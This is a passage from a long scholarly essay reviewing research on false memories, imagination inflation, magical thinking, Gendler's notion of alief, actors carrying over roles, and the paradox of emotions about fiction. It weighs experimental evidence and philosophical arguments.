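The drop in high ratings is weaker evidence for their view than it looks. The experimenters had chosen events that few people experience, so unusually high ratings would tend to fall when people rated the events again, whatever effect imagination had on low ratings. There is also no good reason to expect that imagining an event would make people more confident it happened if they already believed it did.

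Pezdek and Eddy also expected that if the effect were real, it would be larger in older adults, who are worse at telling what they saw from what they imagined. It was not larger. However, one of the events was finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot. The older participants had been about ten years old in 1933, during the Great Depression, when ten dollars was worth more than a hundred dollars today. They may have found the event too implausible for imagining it to make much difference.

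Later experiments mostly favour the defenders. In nine of the datasets that Brewin and Andrews reviewed, the effect was reliable and the averages were available. Ratings of events people had not imagined rose in five and fell in four. If regression were strong, those ratings should have risen in nearly all nine.

### Could the imagined events be real?

Imagining an event may also remind people that it really happened, and a control group does not solve this problem. One experiment in the review found far more inflation than the rest. After people imagined the events, belief rose from 1.86 to 5.50 for unpleasant events and from 2.02 to 5.54 for pleasant ones. But the events included giving someone a gift for no special reason, which most people have probably done and forgotten. Ratings also rose by about two points for events that nobody had imagined, so having time to think may have been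 enough to remind people of some of them.

Mazzoni and Memon avoided this problem in 2003 by choosing an event that could not have happened. They had some of their 72 students imagine having a skin sample taken from their little finger, a medical procedure that nobody used in the country where the students lived. Other students imagined having a milk tooth extracted, which was common there.

Confidence rose for both events, but by less than half a point for the impossible one. According to Brewin and Andrews, the statistics are hard to interpret because the analysis combined the two events and because confidence fell among students who had not imagined them. Part of the difference between those students and the ones who had imagined the events therefore came from this unexplained fall. The experiment is some evidence that imagining an event that never occurred can slightly raise belief in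 it.

Researchers can also stage the events that people later try to remember. Goff and Roediger (1998) had people perform some simple actions in the laboratory and imagine others. *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (Thomas and Loftus, 2002) used the same approach with 210 participants. In the first session, participants performed or imagined familiar actions, such as flipping a coin, and bizarre ones, such as sitting on dice. A day later they imagined actions, some of them new. Two weeks after that, the researchers tested their memory of the first session. The more often people had imagined an action on the second day, the more likely they were to wrongly claim that they had performed it on the first.

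This design avoids both objections. The researchers do not select low ratings, so regression to the mean cannot explain the results, and they have a record of what each person did. However, flipping a coin on request is a dull event that is easy to confuse with imagining it, especially when both took place in the same laboratory a day apart. The childhood experiments also differ because repeated imagining did not reliably increase belief in the three reviewed datasets that tested it. The laboratory results are good evidence that people can mistake imagined actions for performed ones, but a poor guide to how often they will do so with a significant childhood event.

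### Believing, picturing and remembering

People can believe that an event happened to them without remembering it. For example, everyone believes that they were born, although nobody remembers their birth. A person can also know from family photographs that they visited New York at age two without being able to picture any of the visit.

People can also have a vivid image of an event they no longer believe happened to them. For example, someone may picture a childhood accident clearly but conclude, after talking to their parents, that it happened to their brother. Psychologists call this a non-believed memory.

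Brewin and Andrews therefore separate three things that researchers might measure:

- **Autobiographical belief** is the belief that an event happened to oneself.
- **Recollective experience** is what comes to mind when one tries to remember the event, usually a visual image.
- **Memory confidence** is the conviction that this image is an accurate record of what happened.

On their account, a person has a full memory only if they have both an image and confidence in it. Imagination inflation experiments mostly measure autobiographical belief. A person who moves from 2 to 3 on the scale after imagining that they broke a window with their hand has not necessarily remembered anything, and may still be fairly sure it never happened.

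Even when people say they "remember" an event, they may only believe that it happened. In one study, about two-thirds of participants appeared to say that they remembered film footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such footage existed. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of this group turned out to mean only that they believed they had seen it. That leaves about 13% of all participants with anything like a false recollection.

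### What happens when a parent seems to confirm the event?

The best-known false memories come from a different procedure, called memory implantation. Researchers ask a participant's family about real childhood events and check that a particular event never happened. They then tell the participant that the family remembers the event, and ask the participant to try to recall it over two or three sessions. Participants may hear that they spilled a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding, or see a doctored photograph of themselves in a hot-air balloon.

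These participants were misled about whether the event happened, so their belief in it is not leakage in the sense used here. When a researcher tells someone that their mother remembers the balloon ride, that person has a decent reason to think it took place, whereas someone in an imagination inflation experiment has only their own imagining to go on.

Implantation experiments can still show what imagination adds to a false report. Hyman and Pentland told 65 students about the punch bowl, then asked some just to think about the event and others to picture it with guidance. About 12% of those who thought about it reported some recollection, compared with 36% of those who pictured it. In the same two groups, 9% and 25% reported clear memories. The groups were small, but comparing them within one experiment is a more direct test than comparing separate experiments.

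Experiments that give people false feedback also suggest that imagining an event can make people believe it happened. A computer program or a therapist tells participants that they probably had a certain experience as children, such as loving asparagus the first time they tried it. In eight of the datasets that Brewin and Andrews reviewed, belief rose by more than two points in at least one condition. Six of those eight also involved guided imagery, compared with only one of the 11 datasets with smaller increases. The experiments differed in other ways, so imagery may not explain all of the difference.

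### How common are implanted memories?

Published estimates of how many healthy young adults form false memories of suggested events range from 0% to 65%. Part of this variation comes from which event is suggested. In a small experiment that suggested two events, 15% of participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall, and none remembered receiving an enema. Much of the rest comes from differences in what researchers counted as a memory.

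Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, collected the original transcripts of 423 participants and had new raters code them all by one standard. A report counted as a false memory only if the person at least moderately accepted the event, described some imagery, added details the researchers had not supplied, and did not end by denying that they remembered it. Reports with more imagery and detail counted as "full" memories, and those that also showed strong acceptance counted as "robust".

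About 30% of participants had a false memory by this standard. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it, and 36% showed no sign of either accepting or remembering it. The remaining 10% described the event vividly but said they had no memory of it.

Working from the published results, Brewin and Andrews estimated 47% or 15%, depending on the standard. The figures look less contradictory when we compare what each one measures.

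| What counts | Share of participants | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the event to some degree, with or without a memory | 53% | Scoboria and colleagues |
| Any recollection, including vague images and speculation | 47% | Brewin and Andrews |
| A partial, full or robust false memory | 30% | Scoboria and colleagues |
| A full or robust false memory | 22% | Scoboria and colleagues |
| A full memory, with evidence of confidence in it | 15% | Brewin and Andrews |

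Under the strictest definitions, the two analyses differ by about seven percentage points, a small gap given that they covered different experiments. The two teams disagree more sharply about what the numbers mean. Brewin and Andrews concluded that people are less susceptible to false childhood memories than many psychologists had claimed. Scoboria and colleagues objected that averaging over very different procedures produces a figure that can be mistaken for a general limit. Some of the experiments included conditions that the experimenters expected to produce few false memories.

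The objection is sound, and it also applies to the 30% figure. False memories were more common when the suggestion included personal details, such as the name of a real teacher (39.6%, against 24.0% without them), and when people were asked to imagine the event (37.3%, against 19.0%). They were slightly less common when people saw a doctored photograph, perhaps because a photograph leaves less to imagine. The rate was 46.1% in conditions with personal details, imagining and no photograph. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these combinations, so the comparisons can't show how much each factor contributed.

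After the last session in two of the eight experiments, the 116 participants rated their belief that the event had happened. Half gave a rating above the midpoint, and 28% gave the highest possible rating. Average belief did not differ reliably between people whose reports counted as false memories and people whose reports did not. The researchers took no earlier ratings for comparison, but it appears that a parent's supposed testimony can persuade people whether or not they manage to picture the event.

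Whether people believe an event happened may matter more in practice than whether they remember it. Scoboria and colleagues cite an analysis of false suggestions about childhood food experiences, in which remembering the event had no further effect on behaviour once people believed it had happened.

### Lost in the mall again

In the most famous implantation experiment, published in 1995, Loftus and Pickrell suggested to 24 adults that they had once been lost in a shopping mall. The often-quoted figure of 25% comes from this experiment and includes partial memories. A report could count as partial if the person recalled parts of the event and speculated about how and when it might have happened.

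In 2023, Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. They coded 35% as having a false memory. This is evidence that the original result was not a fluke of a tiny sample, but a larger sample doesn't settle what should count as a memory. Andrews and Brewin later went through the reports and objected that some contained little of the suggested event, and that others might describe real occasions when the participant had been lost.

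Children often get lost briefly, and a parent may never have known or may have forgotten, so a relative's denial is weaker evidence than it would be for a balloon ride. But a real memory of being lost in a park becomes partly false if the person moves it to the mall the researcher described. Many false memories probably begin with real events like this, so researchers would count too few if they excluded every report with some truth in it and too many if they included them all.

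### Implanting memories without asking the family

*A New Method to Implant False Autobiographical Memories* (Otgaar, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced blind implantation, which avoids the slow process of contacting relatives. Researchers ask people which events they experienced as children, then later tell them they reported an event that they had denied experiencing.

In a recent experiment, *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency on the Implantation*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues used this method to test whether it matters how plausible an event is and how often it supposedly happened. They first asked 855 people about 20 events. A week later, 103 of them completed a second survey listing four events they had reported and one they had denied. The denied event was either losing a toy or almost drowning in the ocean, and the survey presented it as having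 happened either once or repeatedly. Participants rated their belief and recollection, imagined the event in detail, and rated both again.

*Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports false belief rates of 52% for losing a toy once and 10% for almost drowning once. When the event had supposedly happened repeatedly, the rates were 38.5% for losing a toy and 22.7% for almost drowning, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. False memories were rarer, at 9% to 16% before the imagination exercise.

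The 52% is 13 of 25 people, and most of them had probably lost a toy at some point. They read in the survey that they had reported the event themselves, which would be a sensible reason to reconsider. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have recovered a true memory, and plan to use events they can verify. Almost drowning is a better test because people are less likely to forget it, and it produced far fewer false beliefs when the survey suggested that it had happened once.

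Imagining the event had no statistically significant effect on false belief. With only 103 people, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as imagination inflation usually is, so the result is only weak evidence against it. But the result does suggest that most of the false beliefs came from what the survey told people rather than from picturing the event.

### How people tell imagination from reality

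Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates perception from imagination. Rivadulla-Duró describes two ways it can fail. In a hallucination, a person mistakes something they are imagining for something they are perceiving. In imagination inflation, as many psychologists explain it, a person mistakes something they imagined earlier for something that happened.

Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, which retain traces of the effort that went into inventing them. Childhood events are harder to sort into real and imagined because real memories of them have often faded until they are just as sketchy as imagined ones. Personal details should make it even harder to tell the two apart. If the suggestion names a person's actual teacher, they can picture a real face and a real classroom, and the image will resemble a real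 memory in the ways people use to recognize one.

Imagining an event may also just make it feel familiar. A person who rates the broken window again may notice that it comes to mind easily and take this as a sign that it happened. Similarly, readers in the story experiments thought they had long known an answer they had just read. A study of predictions gives this explanation some support. Carroll (1978) found that voters who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election thought his victory more likely than those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. The election had not yet taken place, so they can't have mistaken the image for a memory. A similar effect could raise ratings of childhood events without any failure of reality monitoring.

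Seeing and imagining use many of the same visual areas of the brain, so the brain must have some way to tell, in the moment, whether activity there comes from the outside world. In 2023, Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming proposed that the brain combines imagined and perceived signals and compares their total strength with a threshold. If the total is above the threshold, the person experiences the content as real. Mental images are normally too weak to reach it, which is why people seldom confuse imagining with seeing.

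In their experiments, people imagined a pattern of tilted lines while looking for a faint pattern on a noisy screen. They were more likely to report seeing a real pattern when they were imagining the same one, as one would expect if the imagined and seen signals added together. A 2025 follow-up using brain scans found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in vision, was stronger when people judged a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it.

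The threshold account explains confusion about a faint pattern better than it explains false beliefs about childhood. Students who imagine putting a hand through a window don't think at the time that they are seeing it happen. Any mistake comes later, when they interpret the event's familiarity or the image in their memory. Memory might have a similar threshold, with people accepting an image as a record of the past once it is vivid enough, but vividness can't be the only test. The 10% of implantation participants who described the event vividly and still denied remembering it had images about as good as those in partial false memories. They must have had some other reason to reject the images, such as remembering that they had just made them up.

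## Why do people act against what they know to be true?

People are reluctant to drink water sweetened with sugar from a bottle labelled "sodium cyanide", even when they watched someone pour the sugar in and put the label on the bottle themselves. They know the label is false and tend to find their reluctance silly. Philosophers disagree about what state of mind this is. If it is a kind of belief, things people know to be false enter their beliefs more often than they would admit. If it isn't, people can feel and act as if a falsehood were true while their beliefs stay correct.

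### The cyanide label

In a study of magical thinking, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had participants watch sugar from a commercial package being poured into two clean bottles. The participants then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. According to Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Head versus heart*, most participants were then more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the "cyanide" bottle. A poison label is normally a good reason to avoid a bottle, but these participants knew that both bottles held sugar and that they had chosen where to put the label themselves.

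Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, explained such reactions with two "laws" that anthropologists had used to describe magical beliefs in traditional cultures. Under the law of contagion, brief contact permanently transfers properties from one thing to another. For example, participants no longer wanted a drink that a sterilised, dead cockroach had touched. (Gendler's imaginative contagion is a different idea that involves no contact.) Under the law of similarity, "the image equals the object". Participants rejected fudge in the shape of dog faeces, and they threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked. All 50 participants showed signs of these laws.

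The similarity cases are closer to fiction, because the harmful thing was never there. A cockroach did touch the juice, and a cautious person might wonder whether the cockroach was fully sterile. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) describes an experiment with fudge that leaves less room for doubt. Participants ate a square piece, then saw two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a plain disc and the other like realistic dog faeces. They knew that the pieces differed only in shape, but were still very reluctant to eat the one that looked like faeces.

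### Labels that say "not poison"

In 1990, Rozin, Markwith and Ross tested how people respond to a true label. An experimenter poured sugar into two brown bottles, and participants labelled one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The second label also had a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". The experimenter then stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of unsweetened Kool-Aid and asked participants to choose a cup.

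Participants were reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though somewhat less so than people in the original experiment, where the label simply said cyanide. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* concludes that people seem to ignore negatives in this kind of magical thinking. Similarly, the students who read about the warehouse fire kept mentioning the paint and gas after the police had ruled them out.

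There are other possible explanations. A skull and crossbones may be alarming whatever word stands next to it. "Not poison" is also an odd label for a bottle of sugar, and in a shop it would make customers suspicious. Participants had no reason for suspicion, since they had seen the sugar and placed the label themselves, but they might still have reacted out of habit. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by leaving out the picture and adding a label such as "not sawdust", which is just as odd but not frightening.

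The 1990 experiment, by the same research group, also repeated the original finding with a plain poison label, but no independent laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The evidence for sympathetic magic in general is broader but less exact. *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic* reports that the phrase "sympathetic magic" appears in the records of 125 of the 359 cultures in a large ethnographic database, though that count partly reflects how readily anthropologists use the phrase. *Reversing the causal arrow* says that even minimal contact is enough to produce contact effects, and that they are typically permanent.

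### What happens when money is involved

People lose nothing by avoiding the "cyanide" cup, because the other cup contains the same drink, so even slight discomfort is reason enough to avoid it. *Head versus heart* tested whether people would act on such feelings when money was at stake.

In one study, students and people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia imagined wearing a new sweater for three hours, alone in their room. In one version, a convicted murderer had worn the sweater for a day. In the other, nobody had worn it, but the label inside the neck read "convicted murderer". The sweater had been thoroughly laundered in both versions. Some people rated how they would feel about wearing it, some chose between it and an ordinary sweater, and some said how much they would pay to avoid it. The table shows the share of potential jurors who reacted against the sweater at all.

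| How people answered | "Convicted murderer" on the label | Worn by a murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their feelings | 76% | 83% |
| Chose between two sweaters | 85% | 87% |
| Said what they would pay to avoid it | 31% | 34% |

The researchers also asked 32 students for ratings on one occasion and money answers on another, two months apart. Each student judged both sweaters, which gave 64 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, only one answer showed any effect, and in 19 of these it was the rating.

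Rozin and colleagues think money makes people want to be rational rather than follow their feelings. Alternatively, many people may dislike the sweater, but not enough to pay a dollar to avoid it. Under either explanation, few people would pay much to act on the feeling. The questions were hypothetical, so nobody wore a sweater or paid anything.

Some associations had hardly any effect. When students considered renting a holiday apartment whose owner was dying of tuberculosis but had never been inside, 82% rated it no worse than any other apartment.

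### Gendler's notion of alief

Gendler's explanation is that the participants believed the bottle contained sugar but at the same time had another state of mind, which she calls an alief, with the content "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Her first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it must believe it will hold them. But a newspaper reporter saw one woman grasping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other.

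An alief typically has three parts that tend to occur together: a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and an urge to step back. A visitor who keeps walking can still have the alief, because it includes the urge to step back but not the step itself. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three parts automatically, whether or not the person is aware of it.

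Gendler also gives an example from her own life. She had left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining this to him, she began looking through her bag for the wallet so she could put the cash in it. She hadn't forgotten that the wallet was at home, since she was talking about it at that moment, and she wasn't checking in case it was there after all.

People normally give up a belief when they learn that it is false. An alief can survive that knowledge because it depends on associations that experience and evolution have built up. A visitor to the Skywalk may watch a hundred people cross safely and still shudder. Crossing it every day would probably help, by building new associations rather than by providing better evidence.

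Imagination, like alief, doesn't track evidence, but people can imagine most things at will, while nobody can decide to stop finding a sheer drop frightening. It is also fine to imagine a dragon while believing that there are none, but in Gendler's view there is something wrong with someone who believes that the walkway is safe and alieves that it is dangerous, because their reactions don't fit their beliefs. Leakage into feeling and action is also a kind of fault, so alief is a natural candidate for explaining it.

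Gendler's main argument that alief is something new relies on the "not poison" label. To believe something is to treat it as true, and to imagine something is to treat it as true within the imagined situation. Participants who hesitated over the cup believed that it contained no cyanide, and if the label made them imagine anything, it was that there was none. The word "cyanide" must therefore have called up its associations without participants treating it as true, in either sense, that the cup contained cyanide. The label's wording also matters, since a person can know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" describe the same substances and still react differently to the two phrases.

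One could reply that people may have to imagine cyanide briefly to understand "not cyanide". Gendler considers this reply but finds it implausible that a thought someone has consciously rejected all along could control their movements. But her own account also allows a rejected thought to affect what people do, through its associations. We can't tell from the "not poison" experiment whether people briefly imagined poison between reading the label and reacting to it.

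### Is alief anything new?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has posed a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it has the structure of a sentence, such as "this bottle is dangerous", it looks like an ordinary belief, though an automatic one that conflicts with the person's other beliefs, and no new term is needed. If it contains only associations, these seem too weak to explain behaviour. "Salt" makes people think of "pepper" without making them do anything. An association between a photograph, a friend and harm contains no information by itself about who is harming whom, so it is unclear why it would spoil someone's aim when they throw a dart at the photograph.

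A defender of alief can accept the second possibility and point out that Gendler's associations include feelings and movements as well as ideas. If a visitor already associates the sight of a drop with stepping back, they can step back without a sentence-like thought about danger. The "not poison" label also fits this reply. A sentence-like thought could easily include the word "not", but an association between "poison" and danger would be triggered despite it, and participants seem to have reacted roughly that way. The reply works less well for the darts, because few people have practised holding back from throwing things at pictures of their friends.

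Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino object that different combinations of states psychologists already recognised (perceptions, images, emotions, habits and associations) could explain the different cases. The Skywalk makes people dizzy because their eyes and their sense of balance disagree. Gendler reached for her wallet out of habit. The cyanide label frightens people because they have learned to fear the word. If each case has its own explanation, calling them all alief explains nothing further.

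Gendler anticipated a version of this objection and answered that needing three words to describe a state doesn't prove that it consists of three states. Clusters of this kind may even develop first, with belief, desire and imagination emerging from them later. An infant's link between its mother, warmth and pursing its lips to drink might be an early example.

This is possible, but it needs evidence that the three parts behave as a unit. If they do, reducing the fear should also reduce the urge to step back, even if what the person sees stays the same. Gendler also allows that some aliefs may involve no obvious feeling or movement, and the more exceptions she allows, the less her account differs from Currie and Ichino's. Theirs seems stronger for now, although "alief" remains a convenient word for cases in which automatic reactions conflict with belief.

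Eric Schwitzgebel's work suggests that the person doesn't fully believe the walkway is safe. On his view, believing something means being disposed to say, feel, infer and do a range of things. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing, and it is pointless to insist on a yes or no. The woman gripping the guard's arm says the walkway is safe and steps onto it, but she doesn't feel or move like someone who believes it.

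Gendler replies that in-between belief describes other cases, such as gradual forgetting or opinions that vary with mood. She imagines having to cross a glass bridge over a chasm to save her child. She would hesitate even though she was completely certain the bridge was safe.

She uses the same example against an older idea, H. H. Price's "half-belief". Price described people who step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder but go straight under it when they are about to miss a train. He concluded that they half-believe the superstition and drop it when something important is at stake. The sweater results look more like Price's ladder case than Gendler's bridge case, since most of the effect disappeared when people had to think about money. But the results don't settle which account is right, because the people who refused to pay might still have felt uncomfortable in the sweater.

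Schwitzgebel's view is more convincing when a person's contrary reactions show up in many situations. The woman on the Skywalk trembles on the glass, but she would presumably recommend the walkway to her family and wouldn't expect to read that it had collapsed, so it is fair to say she believes it is safe. But a manager might sincerely say that older workers are as capable as younger ones, yet be surprised whenever an older worker does well and keep giving the difficult jobs to younger people. It seems too generous to say that he simply believes what he says and also has a conflicting alief.

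### Which cases of imaginative contagion still stand?

By 2008, Gendler saw her four kinds of imaginative contagion as a special case of something like alief. Some of the four have held up better than others.

There is reasonably good evidence that visual imagery can influence what people think they see. Dijkstra and Fleming found that imagining a pattern made people more likely to report seeing it. However, the effect is confined to patterns too faint to see clearly.

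The effects of motor imagery are also well supported. Athletes and musicians who rehearse a movement in their heads tend to perform it somewhat better afterwards, though physical practice helps more. William James proposed in 1890 that thinking of a movement always triggers that movement to some degree. The improvement is an example of contagion but hardly of leakage, as are the benefits of picturing harmless dogs in exposure therapy.

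Films do frighten people, whatever that implies about belief, but it is less clear that all the emotional cases involve imagination. In *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (2013), Susanna Schellenberg discusses a film in which a tiger leaps toward the camera. One viewer is frightened by the danger within the story while knowing that the tiger is only on film. Another recoils because, for a moment, the tiger seems real. Schellenberg argues that the second reaction doesn't involve imagination. If she is right, reactions to the Skywalk and the fudge don't either, since people respond to what they see without having to imagine anything.

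Social priming has fared worst. In a typical experiment, John Bargh and his colleagues had people form sentences from scrambled words, some associated with rudeness or politeness, to see whether the words would affect how they behaved. In the best-known such experiment, words associated with old age apparently made people walk more slowly. Gendler wrote in 2008 that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon "beyond any reasonable doubt".

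That confidence was misplaced. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with automatic timing and found no effect. In a second experiment, people did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Another well-known study found that people who imagined a typical professor then answered more general-knowledge questions correctly. In 2018, 23 laboratories tested this on more than 4,000 people and found practically no difference. It is no longer reasonable to cite social priming as evidence that thinking about a type of person makes people act like one, though some other kinds of priming are real, such as recognising the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor".

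Gendler's case for alief doesn't depend on these experiments, because the Skywalk and fudge examples support it without them. But her claim that contagion is more common than philosophers had recognised loses much of its support.

The failures also affect Blaauw's reply to Gendler. *Belief and pretense* argues that contagion should change how we understand imagination and which mechanisms we think can form beliefs. The first claim is plausible even if only the visual and motor cases hold up. The second requires cases in which imagining something produces a belief, and none of the four kinds clearly does this. Imagination inflation is better evidence for the second claim, though the increase in belief is usually small.

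### Actors who keep their character's attitudes

Actors sometimes say that a role has changed how they behave offstage. Fisher's *Infectious Imagination* quotes a theatre student called Allen, who noticed himself walking around campus like his character, with the same bad attitude toward everything he saw. The writer Isaac Butler recalled staring at a wall for hours after performances, trying to return to normal, and hating the person he became during rehearsals.

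Fisher distinguishes two forms of contagion. In immediate contagion, a state of mind continues after the performance, as when an actor is still gloomy after playing a tragic part. In delayed contagion, the actor leaves the character behind but slips back into its ways of thinking later, perhaps after some days.

He attributes the immediate form to how closely acting resembles the real thing. An actor who imagines being angry has to speak and move as an angry person would, and the more the imagined attitude works like a real one, the harder it should be to drop. He attributes delayed contagion to habit. Allen rehearsed the walk until he did it without thinking, and people can rehearse a way of thinking too. Since habits need a lot of repetition, this would explain why actors and dedicated role-players report the problem more than people who have only read the play.

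Habit explains the walk well, so the walk is a doubtful example of imagination leaking into action. Allen walked that way in every rehearsal, and a dancer who learned the same steps without imagining any character might also repeat them on the way home. The character's bad attitude is the more interesting part of the story, but we have only Allen's word for it. Actors whose roles don't affect them offstage have no reason to mention it, so we can't judge from these accounts how common the problem is.

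Philosophers also disagree about what happens to an actor who becomes immersed in a part. Schellenberg thinks that imagination and belief lie on a continuum, and that immersion moves the actor along it toward belief. Fisher reports that Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett think immersed actors are still only imagining but have stopped noticing that they are. Even Schellenberg thinks the actor keeps many ordinary beliefs. She points out that a child playing a crocodile has to know where her arms are to use them as jaws.

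Fisher cites studies by Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson in which people who had controlled a tall figure in virtual reality later negotiated more confidently outside it than people who had controlled a short one. This is called the Proteus effect. It deserves some caution because, like social priming studies, the experiments report a change in behaviour after a brief encounter with a type of person. Fisher also cites classic experiments in which people who argued publicly for a view they rejected moved toward it. Unlike readers of fiction, these people had to put the opposing view into words, and they may have found some good arguments for it.

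Fisher is not very worried about the moral risk, because people often struggle to adopt truly vile attitudes even in imagination, and attitudes they never adopt can't stay with them. Actors can also keep some distance from a role, although the performance may suffer. Dramatherapists, who use acting as treatment, have patients "de-role" afterwards by taking off a costume or naming the differences between themselves and the character. Fisher suggests that contagion is more common in theatre than in dramatherapy partly because actors seldom de-role. A drama school could test this by having a random half of a cast de-role after each rehearsal and asking all the actors' flatmates, who wouldn't know which actors had de-roled, how the actors had behaved at home.

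## Do emotions about fictional characters show that readers half believe the story?

People cry over Anna Karenina although they know she never existed. Most philosophers reject the explanation that these readers partly believe in her, and experiments so far give it little support. If crying over her did require partial belief, every moving novel would cause leakage, and quarantine would fail far more often than the quiz experiments suggest.

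Philosophers call the problem the paradox of fiction. It consists of three claims that each seem true but cannot all be:

- People feel real emotions about fictional characters and events.
- People feel real emotions about something only if they believe that it exists.
- People who know that a story is fiction do not believe that its characters exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Puzzles and Paradoxes of Imagination and the Arts*, by far the most common response is to deny that emotions require belief. A few philosophers deny that the emotions are real, and hardly any say that readers believe the characters exist.

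### Radford's puzzle

The debate began in 1975 with *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?*, a pair of papers by Colin Radford and Michael Weston. Radford imagines having a drink with a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister, then admits he has no sister. The listener immediately stops feeling distressed, and may feel embarrassed at having believed him. Radford thinks disbelief also prevents distress when nobody is being deceived. If an actor friend offers to simulate agony, then writhes and moans, a spectator may admire the performance but will not weep.

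Radford concludes that people normally have to believe in someone's suffering to be moved by it. Yet audiences weep when Mercutio dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Radford thinks their sadness is real, even though they may also eat chocolates and murmur about how sublime the play is. He thinks they are weeping for Mercutio, not for actual young men who died in similar ways.

Weston replied that a rule about factual reports need not apply to works of art. The man with the invented sister presents his story as true, so learning that it is false changes how the listener responds, but someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* never took it for a report. Grief for Mercutio also differs from grief for a real person, since nobody in the audience can feel ashamed of being too cowardly to save him.

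The actor friend is a harder case for Weston, because he doesn't present his agony as real. But his performance also has no story. If he played a dying soldier at the end of a long play, the same moans might well move people to tears, even though they would believe in his pain no more than before. So the first performance may have failed to move anyone because it had no story, rather than because people didn't believe he was in pain.

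### Are the emotions real?

Kendall Walton argued in 1978 that audiences do not literally fear or pity fictional characters. His example is Charles, who shrieks as green slime on a cinema screen moves toward the camera. Charles knows he is in no danger, so Walton says he is not afraid. He instead feels "quasi-fear", which has the sensations and bodily changes of fear but comes from knowing that the slime threatens him in the fiction.

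Walton compares the film to a game in which a father pretends to be a monster. The child runs away screaming, then comes straight back to play again. In both cases, the person's feelings make it true within the game that they are afraid. This explains why Charles stays in his seat and how a story can be exciting when the audience knows the ending. A child who has heard "Jack and the Beanstalk" many times knows that Jack will escape, but in her game she doesn't know it.

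The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* describes several objections to the idea that these emotions are part of a game of make-believe. Noël Carroll pointed out that people can usually start and stop such a game at will, but he could not choose to stay unmoved by *The Exorcist*. He also couldn't frighten himself with *The Brain from Planet Arous*, even when he was willing to play along. Glenn Hartz recalled going to a tear-jerker to please his teenage daughter. He thought the film was bad and couldn't wait for it to end, but he cried at the climax.

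These examples show that audiences have real feelings. Alex Neill replied that Walton accepts this and denies only that the feelings amount to fear. Whether they do depends on what fear is. On the view usually attributed to Walton, as Kathleen Stock describes it, a genuine emotion toward something requires believing that it exists and has features that warrant the emotion. Few philosophers now define emotions so narrowly. Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Quasi-Emotions Revisited*, calls quasi-emotion one of the most enduring sources of resistance to Walton's theory.

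### Can a thought be enough?

Carroll and Peter Lamarque deny that emotions require belief. On their view, Charles can be afraid just because he has the slime vividly in mind. Murray Smith illustrates how this could work by asking readers to imagine gripping the blade of a sharp knife while someone pulls it out of their hand. Readers may shudder at the thought without believing that they are bleeding.

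Phobias also seem to involve fear without belief. A man may be terrified of a dog he knows is harmless, and nobody would deny that his fear is real. Friend, in *Fiction and Emotion*, doubts that phobias help much to explain emotions about fiction. The man will probably admit that he has no good reason to be afraid, while someone reading Toni Morrison's *Beloved* can give many reasons for pitying its heroine, Sethe. He also avoids the dog, whereas the reader does nothing to help Sethe.

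Readers don't act on their pity for Sethe, but this is weak evidence that the pity is a different kind of emotion, because people also can't help a real person who suffered a hundred years ago. Friend herself argued against a sharp division between fictional and ordinary emotions in a 2022 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction*. Some emotions about fiction motivate people, and some ordinary emotions, such as admiration, may not.

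Radford objected that if the thought of the slime frightens Charles, he is still afraid of something he knows cannot harm him. This objection seems to confuse having a thought with being afraid of one. Lamarque says Charles fears "the imagined slime", and *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination* suggests that this may be all that fearing the slime means for someone watching a film. Charles is frightened by what he imagines, much as Smith's readers shudder at the blade rather than the idea of it.

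The theory leaves some things unexplained, including why merely thinking of a danger should produce fear. It also has to explain why the story of the invented sister stops moving the listener once the lie is revealed. Perhaps the listener stops imagining the sister and starts thinking about the liar. If the liar later turned the same story into a good novel, the listener might cry over it again.

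### Could readers half believe the story?

The remaining solution is to say that audiences do believe in the characters, at least partly or for a moment. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge's phrase "willing suspension of disbelief" suggests something like this. Radford considered the idea that people caught up in a play forget it isn't real, but he thought this "turns adults into children". Young children at a pantomime may shout warnings to Jack or try to climb onto the stage, but adults who weep for Mercutio don't do either.

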